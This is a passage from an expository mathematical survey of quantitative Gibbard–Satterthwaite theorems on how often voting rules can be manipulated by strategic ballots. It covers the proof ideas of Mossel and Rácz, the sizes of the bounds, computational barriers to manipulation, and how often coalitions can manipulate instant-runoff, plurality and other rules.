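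Since ballots now change gradually, we also need to know how many paths pass through a given ranking. We can get from one ranking to another by moving the target's first candidate to the top with adjacent swaps, then its second candidate to second place, and so on. Going from a, d, c, b to b, c, a, d this way takes five swaps, and no such path takes more than m(m − 1)/2.

We don't need to examine these paths individually, because they are symmetric. If we rename the candidates in both the starting ranking and the target, the names change in the same way in every ranking along the path. All rankings are therefore equally common after any given number of swaps. There are (m!)² paths and m! rankings, so at most m! paths pass through a given ranking at a given step.

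The paths in the proof treat a, b, c and d differently from the rest, so we can rename only the other m − 4 candidates. This weakens the bound from m! to (m!)²/(m − 4)!, which is at most m⁴ · m!. Only one voter at a time is partway through a change. All the others, except i and j, have their starting, halfway or final ballots, which leave exactly m! combinations as before. The extra powers of m therefore come from at most three voters, however large n is. If every voter added a factor of m⁴, the final bound would be exponentially small in n.

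At most 10⁴nm¹⁶(m!)ⁿ paths lead to the same manipulable profile. Each boundary in the new graph has at least 2ε(m!)ⁿ/(nm⁷) edges, unless single swaps already produce enough manipulations to prove the theorem. Multiplying the sizes of the two boundaries and dividing by the maximum number of paths per profile gives a lower bound on the number of manipulable profiles. They make up at least 4ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰) of all profiles, which is four times the theorem's bound.

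### The size of the bounds

For four candidates, 100 voters and ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that about 10⁻³⁰ of all profiles are manipulable. The first bound is much better in this case, despite its factorials. The table compares the two bounds for the same n and ε.

| Candidates | First bound, with (m!)² | Second bound, with m³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 · 10⁻¹⁵ | 9 · 10⁻³¹ |
| 10 | 4 · 10⁻²⁸ | 10⁻⁴² |
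| 20 | 1 · 10⁻⁵³ | 9 · 10⁻⁵² |
| 30 | 1 · 10⁻⁸² | 5 · 10⁻⁵⁷ |

The second bound is larger than the first only when there are at least 20 candidates. It falls only polynomially in m, as Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan had conjectured.

Both bounds are far below the true figure for plurality. We can repeat the earlier calculation with four candidates and voter 1's ballot as the tie-breaker. The difference between two candidates' first places now has variance n/2, so it takes any given value near zero with probability about 0.564/√n. Two tied candidates are ahead of the other two with probability about 0.304, and there are six pairs. The share of manipulable profiles is therefore about

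6 · 2 · 0.304 · 0.564/√n ≈ 2.06/√n,

or roughly 20 per cent for 100 voters.

### Random ballots, tight bounds and the number of candidates

Isaksson and colleagues asked whether a polynomial bound also holds when a voter submits a completely random ballot, as in the 2008 theorem. Their first bound implies only that such a ballot succeeds as a manipulation with probability at least ε²/(2n⁴m⁶(m!)³). The 2012 theorem of Mossel and Rácz, which does not assume neutrality, gives a polynomial bound for shuffles of four adjacent candidates, but its bound for a random ballot still contains factorials. Mossel repeated both results in 2020 without proving a polynomial bound for random ballots.

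The best possible bounds are also unknown. Isaksson and colleagues suspected that their bounds were not tight, as is common with canonical paths, and Mossel and Rácz do not believe that their own techniques can produce tight bounds either. In their short review *Election Manipulation* (2012), Mossel and Rácz point out that we would first have to decide what to measure. Under plurality, the share of manipulable profiles falls like 1/√n, but the expected number of voters who can manipulate grows like √n, because a fixed fraction of the electorate can manipulate in a near-tie.

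In the 2015 journal version of their theorem, Mossel and Rácz ask whether this expected number is at least of order √n for every anonymous rule. As stated, the question has a negative answer, because a rule that always elects the same candidate is anonymous and nobody can manipulate it. The condition suggested in the review, that each candidate win with probability at least 1/m², avoids this problem.

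Isaksson and colleagues did not know whether the true minimum for neutral rules falls as candidates are added, and thought it might rise. Mossel and Rácz's later bound also falls with m, but it is not tight, so it does not show whether the true minimum falls. For plurality in a large electorate, the share of manipulable profiles rises from 1.47/√n with three candidates to 2.06/√n with four. But a lower bound has to hold for the least manipulable neutral rule, and nobody has identified that rule for any m ≥ 4 and large n.

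## All voting rules and any number of candidates: the 2012 theorem

By 2011 there were lower bounds for all voting rules with three candidates, but only for neutral rules with four or more. In 2012 Mossel and Rácz proved a lower bound for every voting rule with three or more candidates, which settled the conjecture of Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan.

> Suppose a voting rule on m ≥ 3 candidates is ε-far from every rule that cannot be manipulated. Then the share of manipulable profiles is at least ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶).

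As in the 2009 result, the bound holds even if voters may reorder only four adjacent candidates. If a random voter shuffles a random block of four, the manipulation succeeds with probability at least ε¹⁵/(10⁴¹n⁶⁸m¹⁶⁷).

Two kinds of rules cannot be manipulated:

- rules that elect one fixed voter's favourite among a fixed, non-empty set H of candidates (if H has only one member, that candidate always wins);
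- rules with exactly two possible winners where only the voters' rankings of those two matter, and where moving one of them above the other on a ballot never makes that candidate lose.

The 2009 theorem measured distance from a larger class, which contains all rules that depend on one voter (*one-voter rules*) and all rules with at most two possible winners (*two-winner rules*). Some rules in this class are easy to manipulate, such as the rule that always elects voter 1's last choice.

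### The conflict between anonymity and neutrality

Plurality, the Borda count and most other common rules break ties anonymously, and Mossel and Rácz point out that these rules often can't also be neutral. The conflict in Condorcet's three ballots also arises when just two voters disagree about two candidates. Exchanging their ballots has the same effect as swapping the candidates' names, so an anonymous rule must keep the same winner, while a neutral rule must change it. According to *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022), this argument is so simple that many people regard the result as folklore.

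Moulin showed that a rule can be both anonymous and neutral exactly when m cannot be written as a sum of divisors of n that are each greater than 1, with repetitions allowed. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) contains a newer proof that uses group theory.

With 100 voters, the conflict occurs for every number of candidates except three. For four candidates, we use 4 = 2 + 2. Suppose half the voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d and the other half rank them b, a, d, c. Swapping a with b and c with d turns each half's ranking into the other's, which leads to the same contradiction.

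Even where a rule can have both properties, they can force it to elect a candidate whom everybody ranks last. Suppose 50 voters rank a, b, c and 50 rank b, a, c. Exchanging a and b makes the two halves trade places, so the winner must be c, the only candidate the exchange doesn't move. A Pareto-optimal rule therefore can't be both anonymous and neutral here. The same argument works whenever n is divisible by a prime number no larger than m. With ten candidates, this covers 77 per cent of electorate sizes. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) likewise concludes that the two properties are incompatible for Pareto-optimal rules in most cases.

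Some elections also restrict who can win. Mossel and Rácz mention local elections in Philadelphia where three people on the ballot could not take office. One wasn't a lawyer, as the post required, another was under a court order to leave the race, and the third had withdrawn. In the New York State Senate elections of 2010, a dead man received 828 votes. Similarly, a search engine that combines the rankings of several others must not put a page with adult content first in child-safe mode, however highly the other engines rank it.

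### Two boundaries that share a candidate

The proof starts with two large boundaries, like the 2009 proof, but we now count profiles instead of edges. A profile lies on voter 1's a–b boundary if a wins there and voter 1 could make b win by casting a different ballot.

Even without neutrality, a rule that is ε-far from all one-voter and two-winner rules has large boundaries for two different voters and two different pairs of candidates. If only one voter had large boundaries, the other ballots would hardly matter and the rule would be close to a one-voter rule. If all large boundaries separated the same two candidates, no third candidate could win often, and the rule would be close to a two-winner rule. So at least two voters and at least two pairs have large boundaries. If the boundaries of two such voters separate the same pair, we take a large boundary for another pair. Its voter differs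 from at least one of the first two, so these two voters have large boundaries for different pairs. Mossel gives a short proof along these lines, in which each boundary contains at least a fraction 2ε/(nm³) of all profiles.

If the two pairs have no candidate in common, the 2009 proof applies. The new case is when the pairs share a candidate a, so that voter 1 has a large a–b boundary and voter 2 has a large a–c boundary.

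If a profile lies on both boundaries, then a wins, voter 1 can make b win, and voter 2 can make c win. Fixing all the other ballots gives a two-voter rule that has at least three possible winners and depends on both voters. By the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this rule has a manipulable profile. Isaksson and colleagues also used profiles where three winners meet, but when the pairs of candidates overlap, too many of their paths pass through the same profiles. Mossel and Rácz therefore needed another way to show that many profiles lie on both boundaries.

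### Large fibres

Mossel and Rácz divided the profiles into fibres, as in the 2008 proof. In a fibre for candidates a and b, every voter's ranking of these two is fixed and the rest of each ranking can vary. They call a fibre *large* if at least a share 1 − ε³/(4n³m⁹) of its profiles lie on voter 1's a–b boundary, and *small* otherwise.

Majority voting between a and b with 101 voters has large fibres. If exactly 51 voters prefer a and voter 1 is one of them, voter 1 can change the winner however the voters rank the other candidates, so the whole fibre lies on the boundary. Under plurality with many voters, every fibre is small. Voter 1 can change the winner only if the first-place votes are nearly tied, which depends on how many voters rank a third candidate first.

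Suppose first that the large fibres of each of the two boundaries together contain at least a share p = ε/(nm³) of all profiles. The votes on a and b alone determine whether a profile belongs to a large fibre of the a–b boundary, and the votes on a and c do the same for the a–c boundary. A voter's answers to "a over b?" and "a over c?" have correlation 1/3.

This is the situation that the reverse hypercontractivity lemma from Mossel's quantitative Arrow theorem covers. It implies that a random profile belongs to large fibres of both kinds with probability at least p³ = ε³/(n³m⁹). Some of these profiles may miss one of the boundaries, but by the definition of a large fibre, each boundary misses at most a share p³/4 of all profiles in this way. At least a share p³/2 therefore lies on both. Up to (m!)² of these profiles can lead to the same manipulable profile, so the share of manipulable profiles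 is at least

ε³/(2n³m⁹(m!)²).

For a–b and c–d boundaries, the two votes are independent, so the same calculation would give a share of at least p²/2 on both. But then both a and c would have to win at these profiles, which is impossible, so at least one of the two boundaries has a share p of all profiles in its small fibres. The argument for small fibres needs only one boundary, so the 2012 proof also works for disjoint pairs and does not rely on the 2009 theorem.

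### Small fibres

Now suppose that the small fibres contain at least a share p of all profiles on voter 1's a–b boundary. In a small fibre, a noticeable share of the profiles lie outside the boundary. Lindsey's 1964 inequality then implies that many single-ballot changes lead from the boundary to the rest of the fibre. Boundary profiles where such a change is possible make up at least ε⁴/(2n⁵m¹²m!) of all profiles.

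Let j be the voter whose new ballot moves such a profile off the boundary. If j is not voter 1, the argument from 2009 applies. Voter j keeps the order of a and b, because the new profile is in the same fibre, but voter 1's two ballots no longer make a and b win respectively. So either voter j can manipulate, or a third candidate wins, which gives three different winners among profiles that differ only in the ballots of voters 1 and j.

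The case where voter 1 changes ballots is harder. Voter 1 still ranks a above b, but a no longer wins. If b wins instead, voter 1 can manipulate by returning to the old ballot. If a third candidate e wins, voter 1 can make a, b or e win while all the other ballots stay the same. Fixing those other ballots gives a one-voter rule with at least three possible winners. Either voter 1 can manipulate this rule, or voter 1 is a dictator over the set H of possible winners, and always gets their favourite in H.

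### Dictators over some of the candidates

A voting rule can make one voter such a dictator at every profile and still be manipulable. Suppose there are four candidates and two voters. The rule strikes off voter 2's last choice and elects voter 1's favourite among the other three. Voter 1 can never gain by lying. Voter 2 can gain by falsely ranking voter 1's first choice last if voter 2 prefers voter 1's second choice to it and does not already rank it last. Voter 2 has this preference in half of all profiles, but already ranks voter 1's first choice last in a quarter of all profiles, so a quarter are manipulable.

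The general argument also considers how another voter can change the set H. For a given H, at most a share 1 − ε of all combinations of the other n − 1 ballots make voter 1 a dictator over H, because otherwise the whole rule would be within ε of a one-voter rule. If the share isn't too small either, then in many of these combinations some voter j can end the dictatorship by changing their ballot.

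If the set of possible winners is still H after voter j's change, voter 1 can manipulate, because voter 1 no longer always gets their favourite in H. Suppose instead that the set now includes a candidate x outside H. If voter 1 ranks x first and a second, a wins before voter j's change and x wins after it. The winner depends on both voters and at least three candidates can win, so we can apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem again. A similar argument works if H has lost a candidate.

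The table shows the bound in each case.

| Case | Share of manipulable profiles |
|---|---|
| Both boundaries have a share p in large fibres | ε³/(2n³m⁹(m!)²) |
| One has a share p in small fibres, and voter 1 is rarely a dictator over some H | ε⁴/(4n⁶m¹²(m!)³) |
| Voter 1 is often a dictator over some H | ε⁵/(4n⁷m¹²(m!)⁴) |

The smallest of these bounds, in the last row, holds for every rule that is ε-far from all one-voter and two-winner rules. For three candidates it is about ε⁵/(2.8 · 10⁹n⁷). The explicit bound from 2011, with its constant corrected, is only about 2 · 10⁻¹³ε⁶/n⁷.

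### The theorem for one voter

The factor (m!)⁴ makes the bound useless for large m. As in 2009, we avoid this by changing ballots only through swaps of adjacent candidates and looking for manipulations close to the original ballot. But to know that voter 1 is a dictator over H, we would have to check all m! of voter 1's possible ballots. If we examine only a few nearby ballots, we can find at most a *local dictatorship*, in which three candidates are next to each other on voter 1's ballot and, in all six orders of these three, the one on top wins.

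Mossel and Rácz therefore had to show that local dictatorships either combine into a dictatorship over a fixed set or lead to many manipulations. They first proved this for elections with a single voter.

> Suppose a rule for one voter and m ≥ 3 candidates is ε-far from every rule that elects the voter's favourite from a fixed set of candidates. Then the voter can manipulate on at least a fraction ε³/(10⁵m¹⁶) of the m! possible ballots.

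Again, reordering at most three adjacent candidates is enough. No lower bound on the probability of manipulation can exceed ε. For example, a rule with one voter might elect the voter's first choice on every ballot except one, where it elects the second choice. Its distance from the exceptions is 1/m!, and the voter can manipulate on exactly that one ballot, so the probability of manipulation is also 1/m!.

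The proof begins with two candidates, a and b, for which swapping them when they are adjacent often changes the winner from a to b. If no such pair exists, other swaps give enough manipulations. We then look at all ballots with a directly above b and move this pair up and down as a block. This gives either many manipulations or many local dictatorships that involve a, b and a third candidate.

Next, we move the three candidates of a local dictatorship to the top of the ballot. If we find no manipulation and the local dictatorship remains, we start reordering the candidates below them. Suppose a is on top and wins, but stops winning after we swap two lower candidates. A voter whose true ranking is the new ballot can then undo the swap and get a, their first choice. So if reordering the lower candidates often ends the local dictatorship, there are many manipulations.

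Let K contain a, b and every candidate c for which a, b and c almost always form a local dictatorship when they occupy the top three places. Suppose manipulations are rare. Then a candidate in K almost always wins when the voter ranks that candidate first, and a candidate outside K hardly ever wins. Take a ballot on which some member of K wins, but not the voter's favourite in K, and move that favourite up one place at a time. If the favourite wins on reaching the top, there must be a manipulation at some step. Since manipulations are rare, the rule almost always elects the voter's favourite in K, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is ε-far from all such rules.

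With n voters, the same steps apply to voter 1's ballot, except that another voter may now end a local dictatorship. In that case, we move the candidates involved next to each other on both voters' ballots. This gives a small election with two voters and at most four candidates, to which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. The resulting bound for rules that are ε-far from all one-voter and two-winner rules is ε⁵/(10⁹n⁷m⁴⁶). It is larger than the bound with (m!)⁴ when there are at least 15 candidates.

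### Rules close to a manipulable exception

A rule can be ε-far from every rule that cannot be manipulated and still be very close to a one-voter or two-winner rule. Mossel and Rácz proved that if a rule is within α of a one-voter or two-winner rule, then either at least a share α of profiles is manipulable, or the rule is within 100n⁴m⁸α^(1/3) of a rule that cannot be manipulated.

If the nearby rule depends on one voter, we can apply the one-voter theorem. Either the nearby rule is close to a dictatorship over some set, or that voter can often manipulate it. In the second case the original rule is often manipulable too, because changing the winner at one profile affects whether manipulation is possible at only a few others. The cube root comes from the ε³ in the one-voter theorem.

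Suppose instead that only a and b can win under the nearby rule. In each fibre for a and b, we determine which of them wins more often. If the other also wins on many profiles, then many swaps change the winner from one to the other without reversing their order on the ballot, and each such swap gives a manipulation. Otherwise the result depends almost entirely on how the voters rank a against b.

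Such a rule may still be manipulable, for example if it elects the candidate whom the minority prefers. Mossel and Rácz handle this case with a theorem on yes/no functions that Oded Goldreich and colleagues proved in 2000. If such a function is at distance d from every monotone one, then reversing a random voter's sign violates monotonicity with probability at least d/n. Whenever a and b are adjacent on that voter's ballot, the violation gives a manipulation.

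To get the final theorem, set α = ε³/(10⁶n¹²m²⁴), which makes 100n⁴m⁸α^(1/3) exactly ε. If the rule is at least α-far from all one-voter and two-winner rules, the bound from the previous step gives

α⁵/(10⁹n⁷m⁴⁶) = ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶).

If it is closer, at least a share α of profiles is manipulable, which is more than we need.

### The size of the bound

The following table gives the three bounds for four candidates, 100 voters and ε = 0.1.

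| The rule is ε-far from | Manipulations counted | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-voter and two-winner rules | All | ε⁵/(4n⁷m¹²(m!)⁴) | 4 · 10⁻³³ |
| One-voter and two-winner rules | Reordering up to four adjacent candidates | ε⁵/(10⁹n⁷m⁴⁶) | 2 · 10⁻⁵⁶ |
| Rules that cannot be manipulated | Reordering up to four adjacent candidates | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶) | 10⁻²⁸⁸ |

This election has only about 10¹³⁸ profiles, so a share of 10⁻²⁸⁸ is far less than one profile. The original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is stronger here because it guarantees at least one manipulable profile. With four candidates and ε = 0.1, the general bound becomes stronger only at 226 voters.

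Part of this weakness is easy to avoid. The factor n⁴m⁸α^(1/3) combines two estimates, one of order nm⁶α^(1/3) for one-voter rules and one of order n⁴m⁸α for two-winner rules. If we keep them separate, we can choose α = ε³/(1.1 · 10⁶n⁴m¹⁸), and the same proof gives a bound of ε¹⁵/(2 · 10³⁹n²⁷m¹³⁶). In the example this is about 10⁻¹⁹⁰, which is still less than the probability of a single profile.

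Mossel and Rácz wanted any polynomial bound, so they did not try to optimise the numbers in theirs. They don't expect their techniques to give tight bounds. In 2020 Mossel still called their proof the most general, and no better bound for all rules seems to have appeared since.

The true figures for familiar rules are much higher. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) cites a 2023 theorem by Xia showing that, for many standard rules under impartial culture, a coalition of at most B voters can manipulate with probability of order B/√n as long as B is below √n. For a single voter, the probability is therefore of order 1/√n.

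### Least manipulable rules and other distributions

In their review, Mossel and Rácz ask which natural rule is least manipulable. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) gives an answer, but measures manipulability by the number of extra honest ballots a voter would need in order never to do better by lying, rather than by frequency. For the Borda count this number is m − 2, and no anonymous rule under which every candidate can win has a lower one. This is a worst-case measure, so it doesn't show which rule has the fewest manipulable profiles.

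Mossel and Rácz also ask whether similar theorems hold when votes are not uniformly random, since real ballots usually have some structure. Finally, they ask when voters who could gain from a false ballot actually submit one.

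## What the theorems imply for real voting rules and for computational barriers

The 2009 and 2012 theorems show that manipulable profiles cannot be exponentially rare under a rule that is far from the exceptions, which affects proposals to protect elections by making manipulation hard to compute. Later research gives much more accurate estimates of how often such profiles occur under voting rules in actual use. Their frequency depends mainly on how many voters act together and how evenly the electorate is divided.

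### Searching for a false ballot

With three candidates, or any other fixed number, a voter can try every ballot, so the theorems have no consequences for computational hardness, as Friedgut and colleagues acknowledge.

The later bounds matter when the number of candidates m can grow, because they fall only polynomially in m and hold even for voters who reorder just four adjacent candidates. With 20 candidates, a voter has at most 408 such reorderings to try. By the 2012 theorem, a randomly chosen voter finds a manipulation by trying them with a probability that shrinks only polynomially in m and the number of voters n.

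The voter needs only a program that returns the winner, not an understanding of the voting rule. For a few rules, even computing the winner is hard. Dodgson's rule, for example, elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of adjacent candidates on the ballots to beat every rival by a majority, and finding this candidate is NP-hard. But under such a rule, the official count is as difficult as the manipulation.

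So no rule far from the exceptions can make manipulation hard in the cryptographic sense, which requires every efficient method to fail on all but a negligible share of inputs. A rule could still offer weaker protection if manipulations were easy to find on only a small share of profiles and hard to find on all the other manipulable ones.

### How much protection remains

In 2011, Friedgut and colleagues gave three reasons why computational barriers to manipulation might still work. One was that the 2009 theorem covered only neutral rules, but the 2012 theorem removed that restriction. The other two were that real votes are not uniformly random and that perhaps only a few voters can manipulate.

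The first of these is still a valid criticism of the theorems. Their bounds carry over to a distribution that includes some uniformly random votes, but not to every distribution. However, anyone who relies on a computational barrier also has to show that manipulation is hard for the votes that really occur, and experiments suggest that it is not.

Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, tested how hard it is to manipulate the single transferable vote and anti-plurality. Some elections had uniformly random votes, and others used real voting records. Walsh also drew ballots from an urn and put each one back with extra copies of itself, so later voters tended to agree with earlier ones. In almost all of the many millions of elections tested, the computer easily found a manipulation or proved that none existed.

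For the single transferable vote, searching for a ballot that lets a single voter manipulate the result takes at most about 1.62ᵐ steps with m candidates, or 15,500 steps with 20 candidates. With 100 candidates this limit is 9 × 10²⁰, but the searches usually ended far sooner. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) concludes that finding such a ballot may be easy in any election with up to a hundred voters and candidates.

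These experiments assume a voter with a computer and complete knowledge of the other ballots. People without either may still give up. In *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, which studies the same rule under the name instant-runoff voting (IRV), de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) cite experimental evidence that the effort of working out a useful false ballot can deter voters from trying. For coalitions, the best exact algorithm they know of takes time proportional to m! · n.

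The worry that only a few voters can manipulate is justified for some rules. Under the three-voter rule, only voters 2 and 3 ever can, even if a million people vote. Under an anonymous rule, it makes no difference who casts which ballot, so if one voter with the ranking a, b, c can gain by casting a different ballot, every voter with that ranking can gain in the same way. With three candidates and 1,000 random votes, about 167 voters share each ranking, so a typical manipulable profile gives an opportunity to at least about a sixth of the electorate. But with ten candidates there are 3,628,800 possible rankings, and most voters in an ordinary election have a ranking that nobody else shares.

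A more serious weakness is that the guaranteed frequencies are tiny. For ten candidates, 100 voters and ε = 0.1, the 2009 theorem guarantees only that at least 10⁻⁴² of all profiles are manipulable. The theorems rule out a barrier that grows exponentially with the size of the election, but they leave open whether a voter in an election of realistic size could expect to find a manipulation by searching.

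Two surveys cover the wider debate. Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, review more than two decades of work on computational barriers. In one of their examples, several voters misreport their preferences at once and the least popular option wins, which shows why a barrier would be useful. Walsh (2011), in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?*, summarises the evidence on both sides. This article shares its title with a shorter 2010 paper.

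### One voter and small coalitions

Researchers had long known that, under impartial culture, one voter can manipulate most common rules on at most a share of order 1/√n of profiles. But for rules such as the Borda count and the single transferable vote, the only lower bound came from the 2012 theorem, with its n⁻⁶⁷ factor. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) closed this gap with the coalition theorem mentioned earlier. For a fixed number of candidates and a large enough electorate, some coalition of at most B voters can manipulate with probability of order min(B/√n, 1).

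The theorem covers the single transferable vote, Copeland's rule, maximin, ranked pairs and all rules that give whole-number points for positions on the ballot, with alphabetical tie-breaking. All members of the coalition must prefer the new winner.

To see where B/√n comes from, we can represent a profile as a point whose coordinates are the numbers of voters with each of the m! rankings. Under impartial culture, each coordinate typically differs from its average by an amount of order √n, so the random profiles form a cloud whose width is of order √n. The boundaries between regions with different winners pass through the centre of the cloud, where all candidates are tied.

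A coalition of B voters can move the point only by a distance of order B, so it can change the winner only if the point lies within about that distance of a boundary. The strip of such points contains a share of order B/√n of the cloud. For a single voter, the share is of order 1/√n, as in the earlier calculation for plurality. A coalition of many more than √n voters can move the point across a boundary from almost anywhere in the cloud, if enough voters want the change.

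This picture is hard to turn into a proof because the usual central limit theorems have an error of order 1/√n, which is as large as the probability that one voter can manipulate. Xia therefore had to use more precise estimates. The constants in the result may depend exponentially on m. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* points out that the theorem also can't be used to determine which rule is least manipulable, because it gives the same order of magnitude for all of them.

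Xia also considered a much rarer manipulation, in which a coalition makes the candidate with the worst score win. A small coalition can do this only if all m candidates have nearly equal scores, which requires m − 1 small margins at once. For point-scoring rules other than anti-plurality, the probability with n voters and a coalition of size B is of order (B/√n)^(m−1), if B is at least some constant. With 10,000 voters, four candidates and a coalition of ten, B/√n is 1/10 and (B/√n)³ is 1/1,000.

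### Votes that are only partly random

Xia's theorem for impartial culture is a special case of a result about a three-step model:

1. An adversary assigns each voter a probability distribution from a given set. Every ranking must have at least some fixed positive probability.
2. The voters draw their rankings independently from these distributions.
3. A second adversary sees the ballots and may change up to a share ψ of them.

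Suppose first that ψ = 0. If some weighted average of the allowed distributions is uniform, the highest probability of manipulation the first adversary can achieve is still of order min(B/√n, 1). For example, one group of voters might have the rankings a, b, c; a, c, b; and b, c, a with probability 1/4 each and the other three with probability 1/12 each, while a second group has these probabilities swapped. If the groups are equally large, the average distribution is uniform, although no individual voter's is.

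If ψ is positive, the probability stays above a positive constant as n grows, even for a single manipulator. The second adversary can change ψn ballots, far more than the roughly √n needed to create a near-tie. Both results describe the worst case, so they show how likely manipulation *can* be when votes are partly random. Unlike the quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, they don't guarantee a minimum probability of manipulation for every distribution in the model.

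When the distributions clearly favour one candidate, small coalitions almost never succeed. In our earlier example of a million voters who lean slightly towards a, a single voter can practically never manipulate plurality, because a leads each rival by about 40,000 first places. But a large coalition almost certainly can, because about 160,000 voters rank the candidates c, b, a, and b wins if a little over a quarter of them vote for b.

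### Coalitions of any size

In 1996 Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush studied manipulation by coalitions of any size under impartial culture. According to de Panafieu and colleagues, Kim and Roush showed that the probability of manipulation tends to 1 as n grows for maximin and for every point-scoring rule except anti-plurality.

Plurality with three candidates shows why, since the winner has about a third of the first places, but about half the voters prefer any given rival to the winner. If they all vote for that rival, the rival wins. Pritchard and Wilson's exact figure for 150 voters, 98.2 per cent, is already close to the limit.

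Anti-plurality is an exception because a coalition for b can't reduce b's number of last places. The voters who rank b last prefer the honest winner to b, so they won't join. With three candidates and n voters, b can therefore win only with at most the average number of last places, n/3. If b has fewer than that, b's supporters can divide their last places between the other two candidates so that both end up with more than b. So, apart from ties, the profile is manipulable exactly when some candidate other than the winner has fewer last places than average. In the limit, it is equally likely that one or two candidates are below average, so the probability of manipulability tends to 1/2. For 150 voters Pritchard and Wilson found 41.3 per cent, which is lower because one candidate often has exactly the average number.

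De Panafieu and colleagues calculated the limits for instant-runoff voting using the idea of a *super Condorcet winner*. This is a candidate who, in every group of two or more candidates that includes them, has more than the average number of first places after everyone outside the group is removed from the ballots. Such a candidate always wins, and no coalition can prevent it.

To prove this, suppose a coalition wants to elect d instead. To succeed, it must get c eliminated at some stage while d is still in the race. The voters who put c first among the remaining candidates prefer c to d, so none of them belongs to the coalition. Candidate c therefore keeps an above-average number of first places and can't be in last place.

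Conversely, if no super Condorcet winner exists, a coalition of only slightly more than √n voters can almost always manipulate in a large electorate under impartial culture. The limiting probability of manipulation is therefore the probability that there is no super Condorcet winner. This probability was computed by numerical integration and checked against simulations with 100,000 profiles for each data point. In the table, *plurality with runoff* means a second round between the two candidates with the most first places.

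| Candidates | Instant-runoff voting | Plurality with runoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 100% |
| 6 | 62.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 88.0% | 100% |
| 14 | 96.2% | 100% |

The two rules are identical for three candidates but very different for four. Under plurality with runoff, the voters who prefer a to the winner c can arrange for a to face a weak opponent b, instead of c, in the second round. A share α of them rank a first, and the rest rank b first. For b to reach the second round ahead of c, α must be below (m − 1)/m, and for a to then beat b, α must be above 2/3. With three candidates both limits are 2/3, so no α works, but with four, any α between 2/3 and 3/4 does.

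### Elections with a leading candidate

Under impartial culture, the probability that some coalition can manipulate tends to 1 for so many rules as the electorate grows that the model is of little use for comparing them. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* instead uses a model called *perturbed culture*, in which each voter has one particular ranking with probability θ and a uniformly random ranking otherwise. Each standard rule has a critical value of θ, below which the probability of manipulability still tends to 1 and above which it tends to 0. If the critical value is low, even a slight advantage for the leading candidate is enough to protect a large election.

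| Rule | Critical θ, five candidates | Critical θ, ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality with runoff | 0.091 | 0.149 |
| Maximin, ranked pairs | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Plurality | 0.231 | 0.286 |
| Copeland's rule | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Borda count | 0.500 | 0.727 |
| Anti-plurality | 1 | 1 |

For plurality, the critical value of θ is (m − 2)/(3m − 2). The leading candidate receives a share θ + (1 − θ)/m of the first places, and a share (1 − θ)/2 of the voters prefer a given rival to the leader. This coalition is large enough exactly when its share exceeds the leader's, which happens when θ is below the critical value. With three candidates, the critical value is 1/7, or about 0.143. The election in which a leads by 40,000 votes has θ = 0.04, well below it.

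Anti-plurality does well under impartial culture but does worst here, where one ranking is favoured. That ranking gives extra last places to only one candidate, so all the others have fewer than average, and a coalition can change which of them wins.

The study also tested the model on two collections of preference profiles with three to eleven candidates. One has 11,215 profiles based on Netflix ratings, with up to 91,880 voters. The other has 10,044 profiles based on political elections collected by the organisation FairVote, with up to 299,107 voters. For five candidates, ranking the rules by critical value gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the share of manipulable profiles in both collections, apart from a few rules such as Coombs' rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places. The political data are less varied than the number of profiles suggests,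 because all 10,044 are altered versions of 162 originals. Where voters left candidates unranked, their rankings were completed at random.

Instant-runoff voting was manipulable on less than 12 per cent of the Netflix profiles for every number of candidates. Under impartial culture, which assumes evenly balanced votes, the limit for ten candidates is 88 per cent, so that assumption greatly exaggerates the risk for this rule.

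*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about the most resistant rules. It simulated three-candidate elections under 54 rules, using two sources of survey data, two models that place voters and candidates in a space of opinions, impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture. Apart from dictatorships, the most resistant rules were instant-runoff voting and a variant that first checks whether one candidate beats every other by a majority. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman consider impartial culture unrealistic because it implies that all candidates in a large plurality election receive almost the same number of votes.

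De Panafieu and colleagues prefer to interpret these frequencies as a measure of regret, meaning how often a group of honest voters would discover after the election that they could have obtained a result they all prefer. They prefer this interpretation because the frequencies don't predict how often coalitions will form, which would require thousands of voters to identify their common interest and coordinate their ballots.

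### The value of a lie in honest votes

*How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* measures how much power a false ballot gives a voter, which the frequency of manipulation doesn't show. A rule's *manipulation leverage* is the number of extra honest ballots, all with the voter's own ranking, needed to always do at least as well as the best lie.

In the nine-voter plurality election from the beginning, a and b have four first places each, and the last voter, who ranks c, b, a, can make b win by falsely ranking b first. To do at least as well honestly, this voter would need four extra copies of their honest ballot. With three, c would tie with a and b, and a would win the alphabetical tie-break. With four, c would win.

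In our first Borda example, which has two voters and four candidates, the lowest total wins, and the second voter can lie to make c win instead of a. Adding one honest ballot would not be enough to elect c, because a and c would tie at five points each and a would win the tie-break. Adding two would elect c, with six points to a's seven, so the lie is worth two extra honest ballots. In both examples, the lie is worth as much as the rule allows for an election of that size.

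| Rule | Manipulation leverage | Ten candidates, 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | m − 2 | 8 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 500 |
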